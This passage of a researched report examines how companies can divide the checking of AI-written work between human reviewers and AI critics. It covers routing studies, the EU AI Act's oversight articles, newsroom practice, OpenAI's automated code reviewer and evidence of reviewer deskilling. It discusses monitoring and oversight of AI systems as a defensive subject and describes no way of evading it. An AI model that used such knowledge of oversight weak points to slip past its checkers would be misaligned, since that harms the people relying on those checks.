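The DeepMind study covered one task, with a checker trained for it. The checker's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and people did clearly better on the sentences where its confidence was low. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for AI, on which a screening model scored below 70%, and fitted their routing policies across several different tasks together. When Sonnet's answers to the cultural questions were split, people were right in 33 of the 50 disagreements in which one side was right. On the puzzles, they were right in only 11 of 28. Low AI confidence was therefore a good reason to ask people about the cultural questions but a bad reason to ask them about the puzzles.

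The two teams also judged success differently. DeepMind's 1.6-point gain is over the AI alone, which is comparable to the newer study's 0.9-point gain over Sonnet. DeepMind also chose its threshold with knowledge of the answers, while the newer study fitted its policies on separate items. After allowing for these differences, the results don't contradict each other. Routing by confidence seems to help somewhat on a single, well-measured task, and a company should expect less from a rule that covers many kinds of work.

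### What to show the person who gets the item

The two studies agree that people should not simply see the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences with low AI confidence. Showing only the search results and the quotes the AI had selected raised the average person's accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, but made no real difference when it was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it).

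When people also saw the AI's explanations and verdicts, they did even better on the items where the AI was right, scoring about 85%. But they relied on it too much and did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, so the help didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy.

Shi and colleagues gave some people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. For others, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in its own answers where it was confident. People with either kind of help corrected about 21% of the AI's errors, compared with about 36% for people without help. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% and 64.5% with help, 62.5% without), because people with help agreed with the AI more often when it was right.

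The help often included the right answer, but people often didn't pick it. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The researchers collected each group's data separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the drop from 36% to 21% may reflect differences between the groups. The drop still fits the DeepMind result.

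For the heat-pump report, this suggests giving the office worker the sentence and the table from the field trial, without the critic's opinion. But the advantage may not last. In a later round at DeepMind, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. In that round, showing verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help.

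### A person or a second model

The more accurate of two checkers can be the wrong choice, because a second checker is useful only where the first one fails. Shi and colleagues found that errors by people and by a model overlapped less than errors by two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, where 1 means that both sides succeed and fail on the same items and 0 means no relation.

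A perfect router choosing between people and either model would have scored at least 78.1% on the test items, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between the two models. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. This supports keeping some human reviewers even when a second AI critic is more accurate on its own. But human reviewers only help if it's possible to tell when to trust them, and the tested routers mostly couldn't do this.

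### Fixed rules by type of claim

A company without a reliable estimate for each item can still route by type. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a statistical rule chose which aspects a person should also judge. The aim was to predict the human reviewers' average score.

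Human judgments on three aspects, added to the AI's scores, predicted the average about as well as human judgments on all ten. The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. So a fixed list worked as well as a rule that adapted to each paper. Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract the human judgments from old reviews, so the study doesn't show how much time reviewers would save or whether decisions would improve.

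The rule assigns people the aspects that matter to the outcome and on which the AI can't predict what a person would say. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, its scores are easy to correct without asking anyone. If it gives every paper nearly the same score for originality, that score provides no information, so a person has to judge originality. Choosing the aspects where the AI and people were likely to disagree most worked clearly worse.

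For the heat-pump report, the equivalent rule is to send every figure used to size equipment to the engineer. The company should use its own records to list such claim types. Shi and colleagues tried written rules about which questions suit people, based on results from earlier tasks, but they did no better than the AI alone.

Some types should be on the list even if the statistical rule never selects them. The rule never selected ethics, for example, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the paper reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which matters a person will always judge, such as safety or legal compliance. A company might do this for fire-safety claims, which may be so rare that its records contain no errors of that kind.

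### What it costs to learn the rule

To learn which checker is best for which item, a company normally needs every checker's answer on every item in a training set. If a non-expert charges $3 per item and an expert $20, 1,000 items would cost $23,000. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one checker about each item and focuses on items where the remaining candidate rules for choosing a checker disagree most. On classification datasets, it matched the accuracy of the usual method with fewer than 40% of the queries.

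A company can also start by checking every task equally, then shift effort to the tasks where the AI proves least reliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) reports that one such method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal split in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer on real survey data covering 68 tasks. Equal checking is therefore a reasonable way to start, and a company that can't set up a more elaborate method may not lose much.

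### Safeguards

As with escalation, the most important safeguard is to have experts check a random sample of the items that the rule passes. In the example, the rule passes 6,000 items as below the 1.5% threshold. To confirm with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1.5%, experts who catch 65% of errors would have to check about 306 of them and find nothing wrong. That costs about $6,100, which the company could spread over a quarter. Tan and colleagues recommend such audits partly because they also supply new data for improving the rule.

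Office workers, like experts, should record their own judgment before they see the critic's comment. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this order because none of their methods used it. If the company keeps both this first judgment and the final one, it can also count how many of the AI's errors people correct and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the comment.

The company has to estimate r again whenever the AI model changes. On robot tasks that were in fact safe, Sonnet was right in 15 of its 16 disagreements with people, while Gemini was right in 14 of 27. A rule that trusted the AI in such disagreements would work well with Sonnet but hardly better than chance with Gemini.

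The same applies when the work changes. Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten other measuring stations, where its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. Their system flagged the new data as unfamiliar and estimated at least a 50% chance of error for every prediction, so all of them went to review. In the monthly example, a 50% risk would send every item to an expert and cost $200,000 a month. A company could instead send experts only the items where an error is most expensive, and check a much larger random sample of the rest until it has new estimates.

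A rule can also send people more work than they can do properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and, when the queue exceeds the limit, slowing the system down, pausing less important AI agents or adding reviewers. It also recommends reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need to check the AI's work.

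## Where organisations and researchers disagree about human checking

Reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills to check AI work, is worthwhile only if they find enough errors to justify the effort. Organisations and researchers disagree about whether they do. European legislators and some employers rely on competent, trained people. An oversight team at OpenAI expects AI to take on much of the checking because people can't keep up with the volume. Others want to protect human judgement, either because AI models tend to miss the same errors as each other or because people who rely on AI may lose the ability to judge its work.

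### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with reviewers in Article 4, which covers AI literacy in any organisation that provides or uses AI, and in Articles 14 and 26, which cover human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and originally required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that duty and asking only governments and itself to encourage literacy. The European Parliament refused, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the two sides settled on a softer duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, organisations must take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they don't have to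 guarantee any specific level for any individual. Legislators explained that a stricter duty would not suit every organisation and would especially burden smaller companies.

So the company with the heat-pump report has to do something about its office worker's AI literacy, but the law sets no required catch rate. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that companies need no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It also warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if somebody comes to harm, and recommends keeping records of the training. Measuring the catch rate before and after a course would give much better evidence than an attendance list.

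The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies somebody from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

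These oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A research report about heat pumps is probably not high-risk.

The best argument for this approach is that somebody has to be able to refuse, since a critic's comment doesn't stop an order. Article 14 also treats human oversight as protection against the risks that remain after other safeguards, so it allows critics to check first.

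But awareness of automation bias does little to prevent it. The physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The law paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty falls mainly on providers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that point to an organisation chart as evidence of competent oversight, but a chart shows only who is responsible for a check, not whether that person would notice an error.

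### The newsrooms where a person checks everything

Some employers have a person check every item and find it affordable. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how this works at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

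At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner, reporters together publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. They may not use AI to write these stories, but AI writes a short version of each finished one. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter checks the short version in a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and that an editor spends another minute or two. Writing it by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes. The reporter therefore saves between one and almost five minutes a story, or between 15 and 100 minutes a day across the newsroom.

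Trattner concludes that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. The reporter already knows what happened and sees quickly whether the summary is right, whereas an office worker with an AI-written report first has to find out what a right answer would look like. This seems correct, and it is the best practical argument for human checking, but it applies only when the checker did the work. Nobody at the property company did the research behind the heat-pump report. The engineers who ran the field trial would spot the false sentence in seconds, but they don't work there.

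Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and "almost never" for an invented fact. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. But without planting errors to test its checks, it can't know about mistakes that the reporter, the editor and the readers all missed. The estimates also come from people with a stake in the answer, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre that Trattner directs.

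Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Both statements can be true, since summarising a finished story is unusually easy to get right and to check. VG has had worse results elsewhere. According to the newsletter News Machines, Steiro of VG showed other newsroom leaders some errors by VGX, the paper's AI news product. VGX had presented news about a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news, mixed Norwegian with Swedish in one story, and included its internal reasoning in a published summary. It isn't clear whether a person had checked any of these.

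A Cleveland newsroom that runs an "AI rewrite desk" takes a similar approach. Its managers acknowledge that hallucinations occur and rely on a series of checks to remove them, the *Columbia Journalism Review* reports.

### How long office workers say checking takes

Office workers describe a much heavier burden than the reporters do. Trattner cites a survey by Workday, a business software company, of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies. They spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 US employees, who said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't.

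Both figures are people's own estimates, and both include repairing bad work as well as checking it. The two hours apply only to workslop, so the average time per document depends just as much on how common workslop is. If one document in ten is workslop, the average is about 12 minutes a document, and if half are, it is about an hour.

Some press coverage goes further than the surveys. In a Futurism article, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the effort of checking is erasing AI's productivity gains. The Workday figure doesn't support that, since losing 40% of the saved time leaves 60%. The article is more useful for its summary of an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. Feigh argues that people who write a document generally know when it is finished, but people who check one don't know when to stop, because they don't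 know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

That helps explain why the newsroom and the office report that checking takes such different amounts of effort. The Bergen reporter can stop checking once the summary matches the story they remember, but the office worker has no such stopping point unless somebody provides one, for example with a checklist.

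### The argument that people can't keep up

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's automated code reviewer, argue that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, and that nobody should assume the code is correct or trustworthy. By October 2025 their reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Even if training doubled their speed without lowering their catch rate, the work would still take about a thousand people.

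They also expect the automated reviewer to improve alongside the system that writes the code, because both use the same underlying model. Human reviewers don't get better every few months. Methods that help people judge stronger systems, such as debate, have so far raised human accuracy only modestly.

The team doesn't propose removing people. It calls the automated reviewer a support tool and one of several layers of defence, alongside monitoring of the models' written reasoning, actions and internal activity. This resembles VG's practice, which also puts a model ahead of the journalist. But at VG a person still looks at the work the model passes, whereas with 100,000 items a day, most passed items would get at best a quick look.

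Follow-up measures at OpenAI, and at the software company where human review fell sharply, showed no rise in faulty code. That supports the volume argument, though such measures count only the errors that are eventually found.

### The case for independent human judgement

The case for keeping human reviewers is that models share blind spots. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's, so people could catch some errors that additional models would miss.

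This argument depends on the person judging independently. People who saw the AI's answers corrected fewer of its errors, so a reviewer who starts from the critic's verdict may add little. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches has a similar aim, but it doesn't require either person to form a view before seeing the system's match. If both start from that match, they may well make the same mistake.

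Someone who favours automated critics can fairly reply that the routers in that study mostly failed to identify when the person was right, and that a correction is of little use if nobody can recognise it as correct.

### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill

Independent judgement also requires reviewers who still have the skill. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article giving its author's personal views, argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI is taking that practice away. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting them may become worse at noticing a missing clause. On this view, better AI weakens human oversight because people hand over more work and get less practice. The author recommends regular work without AI, as pilots have to fly without autopilot, and wants organisations to require overseers to show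 that they can override the system.

This is a particular problem for the newsroom model. Reporters in Bergen can check a summary in seconds because they reported the story. If AI took over more of the reporting and writing, they would lose that quick check. Some journalists already worry about this. Linn Emilie Kalleberg's NTNU thesis on AI in journalism describes a study of a large Norwegian news organisation and takes its title from the fear of becoming "less skilled journalists".

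The best-known measurement is a fall in doctors' detection rates in colonoscopy, reported by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* and cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

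Before the AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that seasonal variation or other changes in the patients might explain the drop. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare in this study for the comparison to rule out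 a meaningful change.

It would also be odd for doctors to lose in three months a skill they had built over 28 years. If the effect is real, a likelier explanation is that they got used to the system highlighting growths and looked less carefully without it. Such a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

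| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so the doctors showed no clear loss of skill and no lasting benefit. For the experienced group, the results are consistent with anything from a drop of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is still possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe use of AI, so this profession is relying on training while the question of skill loss remains open.

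Neither study tested people who check AI-written documents, so together they show only that skill erosion is a plausible risk. Guarding against it can be cheap, though. If the invented company's non-expert reviewers did 5% of their checking without a critic's help, that would use about $1,500 of their time a month, and the checking would still be useful work. Preventing a drop of one percentage point in their catch rate would be worth $2,000 a month.

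### Three quantities behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to three numbers that nobody has measured well for this kind of work.

At the invented company, an hour of training for 20 reviewers costs $720 in wages. If the gain from training halves every month, each point added to the catch rate is worth a total of about $2,900, so the hour pays for itself if it adds only 0.25 points. But none of the training studies discussed earlier measured the gain for document review, so it isn't known whether a typical hour adds five points or none. The twentieth hour probably also adds less than the first.

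**Better models could quickly make the gain from training obsolete.** According to the World Economic Forum article, the best GPT-4 result on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, was 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. The share of wrong answers fell about tenfold, halving roughly every nine months. If the company's error rate fell as fast, from 5% to 0.5%, each percentage point added to the catch rate would be worth only $200 a month, and an hour of training would have to add 2.5 points to pay for itself. The remaining errors might also be harder to notice, and reviewers would need higher pay to keep looking for them.

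However, benchmarks are a poor guide to error rates at work, because companies tend to give better models harder jobs, which can keep the error rate up. Training reviewers in habits, such as opening the source before judging a sentence, should also stay useful longer than training them to spot one model's typical mistakes.

Adding critics helps less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose a critic catches 60% of the company's 500 monthly errors. If it misses the other 40% by chance, three such critics together would miss only 6.4%. But if half of its misses are errors that no critic of this kind can catch, at least 100 errors would get past the critics however many were added. The table leaves out false alarms, and assumes that a non-expert reads all 10,000 items after the critics, at $3 each, and catches half of the remaining errors.

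| | Misses are pure chance | Half of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left after one critic | 200 | 200 |
| Errors left after three critics | 32 | 106 |
| Cost per error above which the human reading pays | about $1,900 | about $570 |

A single critic's catch rate is the same in both cases. The company would have to test several critics and people on the same errors to learn which case it is in, and whether it should still pay people to read the output the critics passed.

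### What would change each side's mind

Those who rely on trained reviewers should reconsider if a randomised trial found that training raised the catch rate too little to justify its cost, or only made reviewers more likely to object. They should also be concerned if the gains disappeared each time the company changed models. The newsrooms could test their check by planting a few factual errors in the summaries. If reporters missed many errors about their own stories, the check's low cost would reflect how little it catches.

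A growing gap between the reviewer's results on AI-written and human-written code would be a worrying sign for Trębacz and colleagues. So would serious errors that the critic had passed but people found in a random sample, particularly if the rate of such errors rose with each new model.

Supporters of independent human judgement could test it on planted errors that an automated critic has missed. If the critic catches 60%, planting about 250 errors would leave roughly 100 for the test. If people working alone caught no more of those than another company's critic did, the case for paying them to find errors would be weak.

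To measure skill erosion, a company could randomly assign half its reviewers to practise regularly without AI help, then test both groups without AI after a year. Equal scores would be a good reason to stop worrying, but if the practice group scored ten points higher, that would justify spending much more than 5% of reviewers' time on practice.

Part of the legal position would stay the same under any of these results. Article 26 calls for a person with the authority to overrule the system, and an automated critic doesn't gain that authority by catching a high share of errors.
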